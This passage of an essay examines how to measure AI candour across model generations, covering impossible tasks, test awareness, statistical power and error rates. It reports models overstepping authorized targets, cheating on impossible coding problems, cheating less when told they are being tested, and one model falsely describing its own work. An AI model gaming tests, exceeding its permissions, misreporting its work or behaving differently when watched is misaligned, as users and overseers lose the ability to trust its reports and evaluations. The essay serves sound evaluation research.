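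An impossible task is useful for comparing generations only if it is impossible for every model tested. If a task depends on a missing file, for example, a stronger model might find a copy elsewhere and finish the work. Testers also need to include similar tasks that models can do, because otherwise a model that always reports a missing file would get a perfect score.

A missing file is also easier for a model to detect than a false memory. A model can check whether a folder is empty, but it has no similar way to check whether a half-remembered date is wrong. A model could report every obstacle it meets and still present guesses as facts on trivia questions, or the reverse.

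Some tests with impossible tasks measure whether a model oversteps its limits or cheats, not whether it is candid. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. *Section 4a* of the summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Opus 4.6 on 45%. A model could pass OpenAI's test by staying within its limits and still mislead its user by falsely reporting success.

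The largest problem may be that newer models recognize planted tasks. In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 detects a test without being told, the test will understate how often it cheats elsewhere, and by more than it does for Fable 5.1.

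The experiment also showed how a candour test can miss dishonesty. Peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's description of its work sounded innocent. But the description was false, since the numbers it gave differed from those in the model's code.

Anthropic's own data also suggest that models are becoming more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares audits in which investigators examined models' internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the results, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we can't tell how much of an improvement between generations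 would persist outside the test.

### Too few failures

As models improve, they leave fewer failures from which to calculate a rate. If a model fails 50 questions and answers half of them wrongly, the standard error of its rate is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The uncertainty in a comparison is larger because both rates contain random error. This table assumes that two models have the same number of failures, that both rates are near 50%, and that the failures are independent:

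| Failures per model | Standard error of each rate | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |

On a 1,000-question test, a model with 50% accuracy fails 500 questions and a model with 95% accuracy fails 50. The test would need 8,000 questions to get 400 failures from the second model. Rerunning the 50 failed questions many times gives a better estimate of how the model behaves on those questions, but not of how it would behave on others.

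Results on public subsets are especially uncertain. The public part of the original AA-Omniscience has 600 questions. A model with a net score of 57 and a failure-conditioned error rate of 50% would have failed about 172 of them. A gap of up to about 10 points in that error rate between two such models could easily be due to chance, even before we consider ability or the grader.

### Fewer errors or more candour

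Someone who uses a model to look up facts might reasonably care only about the total number of false answers. Suppose an old model fails 300 of 1,000 questions and answers 100 of those wrongly, while a new one fails 100 and answers 80 of those wrongly. The failure-conditioned error rate rises from 33% to 80%, but the new model is still better for these questions. It gives the user 20 fewer false answers and 200 more right ones. Its attempted accuracy is also higher, at 92% compared with 87.5%, so the user has more reason to trust any particular answer.

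That argument assumes that people keep asking the same questions. If they give a better model harder questions until it again fails 300 times in 1,000, it will give more false answers than the old model's 100 unless the share of its failures that are false answers drops below 33%. That share would probably drop somewhat, because more of the questions would be plainly out of reach, but at 50% the user would still get 150 false answers.

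Honesty also matters more when the user can't see the failure. A reader can check a doubtful date in a minute, but someone who asks an agent to reconcile a year of accounts may never learn that it couldn't open one of the files. If the agent admitted this, they could fix the problem at once. A low average error rate doesn't help them find the one report that is wrong.

Abstaining has drawbacks too. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten says an AI that told everyone it didn't know wouldn't be worth the electricity, while another asks how useful a person would be if they made something up whenever they didn't know. The total error rate and the number of right answers are the better guide for choosing a model to answer a known set of questions. A new model's behaviour when it fails deserves more weight in deciding how much unsupervised work to give it, because that work will include tasks no benchmark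 covered.
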